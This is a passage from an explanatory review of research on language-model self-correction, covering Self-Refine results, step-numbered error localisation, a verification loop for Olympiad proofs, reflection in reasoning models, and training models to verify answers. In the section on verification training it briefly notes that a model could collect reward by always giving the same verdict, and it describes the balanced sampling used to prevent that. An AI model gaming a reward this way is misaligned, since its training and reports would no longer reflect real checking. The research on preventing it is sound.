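| 95% | 1.1 | 4.8 | −3.7 |

The gain disappears when the solver's accuracy reaches ar/(ar + bs), about 81 per cent here. A better solver therefore needs a better reviewer to avoid a net loss. Above all, it needs one that leaves right answers alone. With an answer key as the reviewer, b is zero and a is 1, so the 90 per cent solver in the table would gain 4 points instead of losing 2.3.

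Newer models show the same pattern. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Self-Refine on 170 contest problems with seven combinations of model and settings. Self-Refine raised DeepSeek-Flash's accuracy from 44.1 to 50.6 per cent without extended reasoning, but lowered it from 88.8 to 83.5 per cent with extended reasoning.

Some 2026 studies count the errors that a review fixes separately from those it introduces. *SciΠvot* (2026) tested five recent models on judgements that arise in running a research project and had them reconsider their answers twice, without telling them whether the answers were right. The first review fixed 422 errors and introduced 302, and average accuracy rose from 39.2 to 44.0 per cent. The second review lowered it to 42.3 per cent. The models could also read more of the project's files during each review, so new information may account for part of the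 gain from the first.

The balance between corrections and new mistakes also differs between models. In *SIRIS* (2026), models decided whether a recommendation still held when the simulator behind it contained errors. When reviewing its choices, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong answers and spoiled 10 right ones, a net gain of 21. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled 15, a net gain of only 2. Self-review no longer reliably lowers accuracy, as it did in 2023, but new mistakes still offset a large share of the corrections.

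### When does correction work?

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the early research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They concluded that models could usually improve an answer if they had reliable criticism of it, but could not produce such criticism merely by being asked. No study they reviewed had shown otherwise under fair conditions, except on tasks unusually easy to check. Models could also correct their answers after training on large sets of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples.

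An answer is easier to check when it splits into parts that can be checked separately. A model asked to name politicians born in New York may produce a list with several mistakes. It can then check where each person was born, which is easier than answering the original question. A proof or a calculation is harder to check this way because whether a step is right may depend on everything before it.

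External tools help with a much wider range of tasks. If a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, any error message contains information that was in neither the question nor the model's first attempt, and may identify the line that failed. In the formula, a good set of tests raises a and lowers b, and an informative error message raises r. A model that only rereads its own work gets more computation but no new information.

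Kamoi and colleagues warn that tools can make self-correction look more effective than it is. Some experiments let the model use a search engine to review an answer but not to write it. The final answer may well be better, but the model might have done equally well by searching first. A code interpreter is less of a problem, because the model has to write a program before it can run one.

Unreliable feedback can be worse than none. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of its right answers, depending on the stage of training, and corrected about 6 per cent of its wrong ones. At those rates, the feedback would raise accuracy only if less than about a fifth of the model's original answers were right. The model seems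 to have treated the message as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence that the answer might be wrong.

Models also seem to have particular trouble with their own mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites Tsui's work on the "self-correction blind spot", in which a model fails to correct an error in its own output but corrects the identical error in someone else's text. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length, the average rate of this failure was 64.5 per cent. If the models can recognise the errors in other text, a lack of knowledge can't fully explain the failure. A developer might therefore get better criticism by opening a new session and presenting the answer as someone else's.

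### Finding the faulty step

A check can correctly find that an answer is wrong without locating the mistake. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tried to make the mistake easier to find by having models write their reasoning one step at a time, with a single observation, calculation or deduction in each paragraph. If a check found the final answer wrong, the model received its steps as a numbered list and had to name the first one it could not justify, without solving the problem again. The system then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what was left.

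In one example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. Its third step used the wrong component of a vector joining the lines, but it first located the error in step four. It kept the incorrect third step, continued from there and got another wrong answer. On the next round it located the error in step three, used a different method and found the correct distance, 7.

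Samanta and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. To judge whether a model had gone back far enough to remove the first error, they used the combined opinion of three Claude models about where that error lay. Depending on the model, the text it kept was free of errors in 36 to 90 per cent of cases. When the same reasoning was presented as continuous text and the models had to quote the faulty passage, they found the error in 17 to 67 per cent of cases. Models that started again from error-free text reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as those that started from text still containing the error.

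Much of the difference came from a problem with quoting. The system could not use the quotation in 27 per cent of cases, often because it did not match the text, while naming a step number failed in under 1 per cent. Where both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters placed the error too late 25 per cent of the time with numbered steps and 30 per cent without. Numbered steps therefore help a model report the location more than they help it find the error.

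With an answer key to identify the wrong answers, the method raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points. These figures have the weakness that Huang and colleagues identified, since the system could try again until its answer matched the key. Comparing the numbered steps with continuous text is fairer because both had the same help, and the numbered steps corrected 34 per cent more of the wrong answers.

Without the answer key, each model had to judge its own answers. On the first check, the models together flagged 55 per cent of wrong answers and accepted 89 per cent of right ones. By the end of the process, the basic version of the method had corrected 10.8 per cent of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9 per cent of the initially right ones wrong. At those rates, the method improves a model's accuracy only if it starts below about 73 per cent.

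The best version passed the criticism from each stage to the next. It also checked answers by writing questions about specific facts and calculations, which the model then answered without seeing its solution. For six of the eight models, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 3.9. A vote among ten samples did slightly better for the two strongest of the six, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, adding nearly 6 points to each while using somewhat more tokens.

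OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did far better. The 20-billion-parameter version gained 15.9 points and the 120-billion-parameter version gained 22.2. Voting among ten samples added only about 5 points to the larger model's score. The two models were also by far the best at judging their answers, flagging 79 and 85 per cent of the wrong ones and accepting more than 90 per cent of the right ones. But plain Self-Refine helped them nearly as much, so numbered steps can't explain most of the gain. These are reasoning models, and Samanta and colleagues had switched off their usual reasoning before the first answer, which averaged only about 500 tokens. Checking and correcting took 20 to 30 times as many tokens. Some of the gain may come from restoring reasoning the models would normally have done before answering.

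### A loop that solved Olympiad problems

The strongest result in favour of self-correction came from much harder problems. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote proofs in ordinary prose and checked them itself, without tools or web access. Their pipeline solved five of the six problems with each model.

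The process had six steps:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer and to admit it if the proof is incomplete.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. Acting as an examiner, it goes through the proof line by line and writes a report of every problem it finds.
4. It may then review the report and delete complaints that are mistaken.
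5. It revises the proof in response to the report, and the new version goes back to step 3.
6. The system accepts a proof that passes the check five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

The second step gives the model more tokens for reasoning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 per call and nearly always used them all on the first attempt without finishing. In step 3, the examiner must quote each faulty passage without repairing it. It classifies the fault as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or as a justification gap, where the step's conclusion may be true but the proof does not establish it. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues checking. Huang and Yang observed that the examiner seldom missed critical errors but sometimes flagged steps that a mathematician would accept. They did not measure how often either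 happened.

For comparison, Huang and Yang cite tests by MathArena, a group that evaluates models on new contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best one for human graders. The chosen solutions scored 31.6 per cent for Gemini, 21.4 for Grok-4 and 38.1 for GPT-5. Huang and Yang do not report the total computation their system used, so it is unclear whether the two methods used equal amounts. A run of their system in which nothing needed correcting would take seven calls, or up to about 230,000 tokens of reasoning with Gemini, while 32 solutions could take about a million. But most runs presumably needed corrections, and the researchers repeated the whole process an unstated number of times for each problem.

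In the first experiments, Gemini also had hints to use induction on one problem and coordinates on another. It later solved both without hints, but needed more computation. All three models failed on the sixth problem. Gemini's attempt relied on the false claim that every tile in a grid must lie entirely in one of two regions.

MathArena later ran the published system on a university mathematics contest held after the code came out. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 94.5 per cent, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants. The model alone scored 57.7 per cent, which would have placed 92nd. This independent test is better evidence than the Olympiad result that the loop greatly improves on a single attempt, but it does not compare the loop with other ways of using the same computation.

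### Why did strict checking succeed?

In the experiments that Huang, Chen and colleagues ran two years before the Olympiad system, the revised answer was final, so a false alarm could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and Yang's system sends every revised proof back to the examiner. A revision that breaks a sound proof must then pass five more checks, so a false alarm mostly just uses extra computation.

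Requiring a proof to pass five checks can be much more reliable than requiring it to pass one. Suppose, again for illustration, that a single check catches 55 per cent of flawed proofs and wrongly faults 10 per cent of sound ones. If the checks are independent, a flawed proof passes all five 1.8 per cent of the time (0.45^5), and a sound one passes 59 per cent of the time. If one proof in ten is sound, 18 per cent of the proofs that pass one check are sound, compared with 78 per cent of those that pass all five. Checks by the same model won't be fully independent, so the real improvement must be smaller. Taking a majority vote among the five would lose most of this advantage, because it would catch only 59 per cent of flawed proofs.

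Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the strict rule of rejecting a proof if any one of several checks finds an error. Results improved steadily as they added checks, while majority voting made almost no difference. Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 Olympiad-level solutions that people had graded, this raised the share of flawed proofs that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini caught from about 66 to 82 per cent, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92 to 85 per cent.

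Proofs suit self-checking because a model can inspect them line by line, and one serious error is enough to reject a proof. A short answer to a common-sense question offers much less to inspect. The model also has to be good enough at finding errors for its objections to be useful. Huang, Tang and colleagues read 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that human graders had passed. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed. In another nine the error was minor, and in the other two the objection was nonsense. For Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. With a verifier like that, stricter checking mainly rejects more good proofs.

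They also tried the 2025 Olympiad with a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and graded the proofs by hand. The model alone scored 13 points out of 42. A loop with 12 checks of the whole proof scored 17, and one with the progressive method scored 22. Seven of the progressive loop's nine extra points came from a single problem, and the score on another fell from 6 to 4. The progressive loop used nearly eight times as many tokens as the model alone. This is a real gain but far short of Huang and Yang's five complete solutions. The studies differ in their prompts, models and number of attempts, so the gap has no single clear explanation, but it is a reason not to expect every similar loop to match Huang and Yang's result.

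BiVerify, a system by Zou and colleagues, uses two different checks instead of repeating the same one. A backward check tests the final answer against the conditions in the problem, as when someone substitutes a solution into the original equation. It can catch a wrong answer even when the argument for it is convincing. A forward check follows the reasoning from the beginning and can reveal a case that the solution left out. The system accepts an answer only if the same version passes both checks, so it must run both again after any revision.

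Over 1,190 attempts by the seven model settings, BiVerify corrected 261 of 647 wrong answers and changed 22 of 543 right answers to wrong ones. Average accuracy rose from 45.6 to 65.7 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for Self-Refine. The forward check alone reached 61.4 per cent and the backward check alone 54.4 per cent. Both checks could use programs for algebra and exact calculation, so BiVerify is not purely self-correction. It also used a lot of computation, averaging about 28 model calls and 534,000 tokens per problem with DeepSeek-Flash, and Zou and colleagues did not compare it with a vote that used as many tokens.

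Models answering without extended reasoning gained the most. BiVerify raised DeepSeek-Flash's score from 44.1 to 71.2 per cent in that mode. With extended reasoning, however, the same model scored 88.8 per cent on its first answer, and BiVerify added nothing.

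## Do reasoning models succeed by checking themselves?

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked. Before answering, they write long chains of reasoning that contain phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. DeepSeek described this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the results made it look as if models had learned to correct themselves.

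DeepSeek started with an ordinary model of 671 billion parameters and trained it into one called R1-Zero without showing it any worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1-Zero, explains the rewards. A program rewarded each response for a correct final answer, which it checked against the known answer or by running code, and for keeping to a set format. In the training method, GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to the same problem, and each one gets a score of

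(r − mean) / (standard deviation),

where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 responses out of 16 are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the high-scoring responses more likely and the text of the others less likely.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training, and to 86.7 per cent with majority voting. The model stayed the same size, so scale in the first sense doesn't explain the gain. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to reconsider what it had written, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the model often marked these reconsiderations with "wait"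 or "alternatively". Nobody had told it to do this, and its accuracy was rising at the same time, so it seemed to have learned from the reward to find and fix its mistakes.

But accuracy and reflection could rise together for other reasons. GRPO gives all the text in a response the same score, so a "wait" that precedes a right answer becomes more likely whether or not it helped. Longer responses also leave room for more intermediate steps, which can make the answer right the first time. Phrases like "wait" are weaker evidence in R1, the more readable successor to R1-Zero, because DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. R1 may have learned some of these phrases by imitation.

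### After the first answer

Comparing a model's first answer with its final answer is one way to find out what reflection contributes. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 responses from each model to problems from five mathematics datasets: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500.

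A separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each response line by line. It identified the quantity to be found and marked every line that gave a possible value for it, without judging whether the value was right. A program then compared each of these candidate answers with the correct one. People reviewed 426 of the candidates and judged that the model had extracted 94 per cent of them correctly. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

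Over 90 per cent of reflections kept the same answer or ended with another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of a model's tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to its accuracy.

The 2 per cent figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because most first answers were already right and models often confirmed the same answer several times. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first and reflects three times on each. If it corrects 4 of its 20 wrong answers, only 4 of its 300 reflections (1.3 per cent) are corrective, but they remove a fifth of its errors.

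Kang and colleagues also stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as it produced a candidate answer. The last two columns here are calculated from their results:

| Test | Accuracy, stopped at first answer | Accuracy, full reasoning | Errors removed by continuing | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% | 40% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% | 30% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% | 57% |
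| Math500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% | 98% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% | 40% |

On average, continuing past the first answer removed about a fifth of the errors and used 43 per cent more tokens. The benefit may be slightly smaller, because the small model used to decide when to stop may sometimes have stopped too soon. Models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, which Kang and colleagues found odd. At least some of this extra reflection helps, since continuing removed more than half the errors on Math500, the easiest of the five tests.

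Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors") that the solutions a reasoning model produces after its first one do more harm than good. They looked at responses in which the first solution, the later ones or both were wrong. Depending on the model and test, the later solutions corrected a wrong first solution in 0.9 to 7.1 per cent of these responses and were wrong after a right first solution in 13.0 to 21.2 per cent.

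This conflicts with the table above. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, Jiang and colleagues report 5.4 per cent repaired and 15.5 per cent spoiled, so stopping early should have raised the model's score. When Kang and colleagues stopped the same model early on the same test, its score fell by 5.8 points. Kang and colleagues divide responses into candidate answers, while Jiang and colleagues divide them into whole solutions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues improved accuracy with a method that discards later solutions, but the method also intervenes in the first solution, at points where the model is unusually uncertain about its next word. The early-stopping experiment is a more direct test of reflection, and reflection helped a little in that experiment.

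Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even less benefit. They sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 kinds, labelling 9,841 by hand and the rest with a language model. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after reaching an answer, it corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of these final checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could reveal a mistake.

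### What do models learn from reflective examples?

Reflection changes few answers, yet training on long, reflective reasoning improves models a lot. To investigate why, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. They chose responses in which the correct answer appeared more than six times and cut each one off after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth. This produced six training sets with different amounts of reflection. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the most reflective one covered about half as many problems as the least reflective.

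Models trained on the most reflective set scored an average of 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least reflective one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. They also wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective examples teach several ways to approach a problem, which helps a model get it right the first time.

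However, responses that keep repeating a correct answer give a model few examples of correction to learn from. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with about 6,000 problems for which they had two responses, one that changed a wrong answer to a right one and one that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of corrective responses in the training data from zero to 100 per cent. Accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points and showed no trend. The chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed around 4 to 6 per cent.

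Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared each of two models before and after it. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points in first-answer accuracy and 0.1 points from reflection, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3. These results are evidence against the idea that reasoning models improve mainly by learning to revise finished answers. They don't address training aimed specifically at verification, which the next section covers.

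### Mistakes caught on the way

In Kang and colleagues' method, the "first answer" is the first complete answer, and a model may write thousands of tokens before reaching it. If the model makes a sign error and corrects it three lines later, the method still counts the result as a first answer. Better first answers could therefore come from better checking along the way. The first answer also comes later on harder problems, which leaves more room for such corrections.

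Researchers can test this ability by inserting an error into unfinished reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine open models and interrupted it 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the way through. They then inserted one of several things: a faulty step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a passage from Wikipedia or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. Each model continued from its own altered reasoning eight times and passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

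The models recovered in most cases, often almost perfectly. Larger models did better, and early interruptions did more damage than late ones. This is evidence against LeCun's assumption that a model never recovers from an error. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text, though, could make the reasoning more than three times as long.

The experiment was easier than ordinary problem solving because it used only problems that all the models had already solved, and because a different language model wrote the faulty steps. The work on the self-correction blind spot suggests that a model may find another model's mistakes easier to spot than its own.

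In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began each model's reasoning with a passage containing an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, to see whether the model would correct it. On grade-school problems, small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output openly corrected the mistake less than 6 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B recovered in its written reasoning 43 per cent of the time on these problems and 82 per cent of the time on harder ones from Math500.

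The models trained on R1's output often gave the right final answer anyway. In 55 to 78 per cent of the grade-school cases, the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the final answer was correct. In one example, the reasoning ended with $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18. Phan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden ability to detect errors. They found the same pattern on new problems, which the models could not have memorised, and when they hid the original question. But the models may redo the sum as they write the final answer, which would fix the arithmetic without detecting the mistake.

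Phan and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished these recoveries from ordinary answers, and made it stronger or weaker. With the inserted mistakes, strengthening it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, while weakening it reduced accuracy to just over 50. Strengthening it made little difference on the normal Math500 problems, where the four models' scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. They identified the pattern using simple arithmetic errors, so it may not capture the checking that harder mathematics needs.

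Phan and colleagues also noticed that natural corrections were rare. Right answers usually came from error-free reasoning, and when errors did occur, they usually remained to the end. The paper doesn't count corrections made before the first answer, and the models it tested were small. Together with the results from planted errors, these findings suggest that models can recover from a mistake partway through, but they don't show that such recoveries account for much of the models' accuracy.

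Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that when a model does correct itself, it does so early. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reflected 62.5 per cent less often in its last solution than in its first. The team also inserted messages telling Qwen3-8B that it had made a mistake near the start of its reasoning. The model properly corrected the mistake 67.1 per cent of the time while working on its first solution, but only about 5 per cent of the time during later ones, when it usually reworded the faulty logic or refused to change anything.

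Correcting errors early also helps more. Jiang and colleagues traced each error back to the one that led to it, which gave them trees of errors that each grew from a single mistake. Correcting that first mistake greatly slowed the spread of errors, but when only a later error was corrected, its source could still cause more.

### Is "wait" a sign of checking?

Some of the checks that follow a "wait" aren't useful. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines reflections that merely confirm a correct step. When the researchers had a model continue several times from the points where it had made such reflections, it often went straight on with the problem instead. It was also less likely to write "wait" at these points, so they blocked the word whenever its probability was low. This shortened responses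 by 8 to 19 per cent across five models, with about the same accuracy.

Other expressions of doubt do seem to matter. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased a model's reasoning without changing its meaning, the model then expressed less doubt, wrote less and made more mistakes. The two results are compatible if low-probability "waits" are mostly habit and other expressions of doubt more often begin real checks. Counting such phrases is therefore a poor way to measure how much a model corrects itself.

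### Prompting deeper reflection

Chen and colleagues distinguish checking for an error from working out what caused it. Models that restarted usually did not identify what had gone wrong. In one exception, a model found that the coordinates in a problem's diagram implied an area of 81, although the problem gave 288 for only part of the figure. It correctly concluded that the coordinates were just for drawing and started again without them.

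They tried to prompt this kind of diagnosis in 62 cases where DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning after the first wrong answer and asked the model to explain the cause of the error, consider what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases (69 per cent).

The prompt corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69 per cent, but all 62 were already known to be wrong, so it had no chance to turn right answers into wrong ones. The same was true of the early self-correction experiments that used an answer key. DeepSeek-R1 answered 87 per cent of the study's AIME problems correctly. At that accuracy, correcting 69 per cent of the wrong answers would raise the score only if the prompt made fewer than about one in ten right answers wrong. Some of the 43 corrections might also have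 occurred if the model had simply tried the problem again.

### How people manage their reasoning

Herd's idea that models lack metacognitive habits drew on *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), in which Li, Kargupta and colleagues compared models with people. They listed 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification, backtracking and self-awareness, and had GPT-4.1 label them in about 192,000 reasoning records from 18 models. For a direct comparison, they collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud about 30 problems and 450 responses to the same problems from 15 of the models.

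After adjusting for length, Li and colleagues found more verification and backtracking in the models' reasoning than in people's. Only awareness of the situation and awareness of one's own knowledge and limits were more common among people. People leave familiar steps unspoken, so their transcripts may understate how much they check.

When a problem had no clear method or answer, people monitored their reasoning about as much as they did on well-defined problems, but models monitored theirs much less. Li and colleagues link this drop to training on problems with checkable answers. Models also verified their steps 71 per cent less in reasoning that led to wrong answers than in reasoning that led to right ones. Checking may not be why the right answers were right, because a problem that is easy to check may also be easier to solve.

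Li and colleagues then tried to improve how models reason. For each type of problem, they identified the order of elements most strongly associated with success and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn it into instructions. The instructions for a dilemma were to identify the conflicting positions, list possible resolutions and then follow the consequences of each. They tested 15 models on 11 types of problem, with 50 problems of each type. Accuracy rose from 59.0 to 64.3 per cent for the five most accurate models, rose by about one point for the middle five, which is within the margin of error, and fell by 3.6 points for the weakest five. On dilemmas, the top five gained 18.8 points.

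These results support Herd's view that capable models have useful skills they do not use unprompted. They are also evidence against a skill that is independent of scale in the third sense, since weaker models could not benefit from the same advice. But most of the advice concerned how to approach a problem, so the gain is only weak evidence about catching errors. Some of the improvement on dilemmas may also have come from answers being organised more like Claude's. For questions without a definite answer, GPT-4.1 graded each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions.

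### Older and newer models

All these findings come from models released in 2025 or earlier, even where the papers date from 2026, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Studying reasoning step by step also requires models that show it in full, which is why Chen and colleagues chose open models. Their results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ may therefore be weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

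Chen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a newer open model. It answered 93.9 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 86.6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and wrote about three times as many steps. Unlike the earlier models, it did proportionally more self-monitoring in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but it still rarely worked out why a mistake had happened. GPT-5.6 Sol's net gain from self-review also suggests that newer models review their work better, although that test did not examine reflection within the reasoning itself.

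## Does training a model to check improve its answers?

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for reaching the right answer. Kang and colleagues found that this training barely changed how often models corrected a wrong answer. Developers can also reward checking directly.

An early attempt rewarded the model for improving its answer on a second try. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6 per cent of a set of MATH problems on its first try but only 41.4 per cent after reviewing its answers. Fine-tuning the model on pairs of wrong and right answers mainly taught it to leave its answers alone, and reviewing them then raised its score by only 1.8 points. The model also got better at correcting the mistakes in the training examples but worse at correcting the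 new mistakes it made as training changed it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer failed too, because the model could earn the same reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. The first stage rewarded correct second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's. The second stage rewarded correct answers on both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a matching penalty for the reverse. The model then got 60.0 per cent of its first answers right and 64.4 per cent after review. Training it for a single attempt gave 61.8 per cent, so learning to correct added only 2.6 points and required two responses per problem.

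### Training a model only to judge

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model only to solve problems and another only to judge its own solutions, then tested how well both copies solved problems. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers.

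Each step of the verification training went as follows:

1. The model answered each of 128 problems eight times.
2. A program compared the 1,024 answers with the known ones and labelled each as right or wrong.
3. The program discarded malformed and overlong responses, along with any problem that the model had got wrong all eight times, since such problems were probably too hard to teach it anything.
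4. From the rest it chose 128 answers to a wide range of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
5. The model judged each of these answers eight times and earned a reward whenever its verdict matched the label. The GRPO method described in the previous section then made the rewarded judgements more likely.

The equal split in step 4 keeps a model from getting most of the reward by always giving the same verdict. Without the split, this strategy could work because most answers are wrong early in training and right later on.

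Both copies trained for 1,000 steps. The table gives their averages over six mathematics tests:

| Model size | Accuracy after solution training | Accuracy after verification training | Tokens after solution training | Tokens after verification training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

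Verification training never rewarded a model for solving a problem, yet the resulting models solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and wrote much less. The largest model used about a quarter of the tokens. Its average score was similar, but its results varied by test. After verification training, it did better on Math500 (74.7 per cent against 70.9) but much worse on the AIME 2025 contest (11.7 against 18.1).

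These averages leave out the untrained models, so they don't show how much either kind of training helped. The closest comparison uses majority voting with the smallest model. On Math500, that model scored 52.2 per cent before training, 54.2 after solution training and 55.2 after verification training, so neither kind of training added much.

Verification training did improve judgement. Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by a different model, and training raised the smallest one's accuracy from 45.6 to 62.3 per cent. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model, nearly five times its size, scored 64.5 per cent, so a fairly short course of training closed most of the gap between them. This fits Herd's suggestion that models lack checking habits that a modest amount of training could supply.

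Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge answers, but this may hold only for very small models. Solution training left the smallest model's judgement unchanged and made the middle one's worse. It did, however, raise the largest model's accuracy at judging to 68.8 per cent, close to the 69.5 per cent it reached with verification training.

### Why would judging help with solving?

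Chen and colleagues think that a model trained to judge detects its own errors as it works. It would then check when something looks wrong and skip the needless checks that lengthen other models' reasoning.

To test this, they collected the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include mistakes. Each version of the model then continued from the faulty opening. The version with verification training recovered much more often than the untrained model, while solution training helped only slightly. This is fairly direct evidence that practice in judging finished answers also helps a model recover from errors partway through. However, as in earlier experiments with planted errors, another model wrote the mistakes, and a model may find its own harder to notice.

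Two other explanations could account for part of the main results, though neither rules out better error detection. First, in the paper's notation, the model is given a problem and a proposed answer but not the reasoning that produced it. If so, the surest way to judge the answer is to solve the problem and compare, which makes verification training partly training in solving problems. Second, the shorter responses may have little to do with checking. Rewarding right answers tends to lengthen a model's responses, as it did for R1-Zero, and training that doesn't reward solutions lacks that pressure toward longer ones.

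### Combining the two kinds of training

Chen and colleagues then tried three ways to combine solving and judging. The figures are average accuracy on the same six tests:

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| 400 steps of judging, then 600 of solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
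| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between the two gave the best result for the smallest and largest models and nearly tied for best with the middle one. It beat solution training by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Moving up one model size added 8 to 10 points, so alternating helped about as much as making the model 8 to 23 per cent larger. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that adding a separate verifier at inference helped far more, about as much as making the model thirty times larger, although that system also wrote and scored 100 solutions to each problem.

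The gain is independent of scale in the first sense, because the model stays the same size. Total computation is harder to compare. A step of verification training generates 1,024 answers and 1,024 judgements, about twice as many texts as a step of solution training, but the texts may be shorter. After training, the largest model uses about 3,300 fewer tokens per answer, so verification training could easily require less total computation for a model that answers many questions.

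The advantage of training models to judge answers rather than solve problems shrank as the models grew, from 1.5 points to 1.0 and then to a 0.5-point disadvantage. Three small models from one family can't establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect a larger benefit in a model a hundred times the size. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing power to test bigger models, and they tested only mathematics. Their labels came from known answers, so verification training needs the same answer key as solution training and does not by itself help with problems that nobody has solved.

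### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

A program cannot check a proof written in ordinary prose against an answer key, as it can a number. DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier for proofs and then used it to train the solver (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*).

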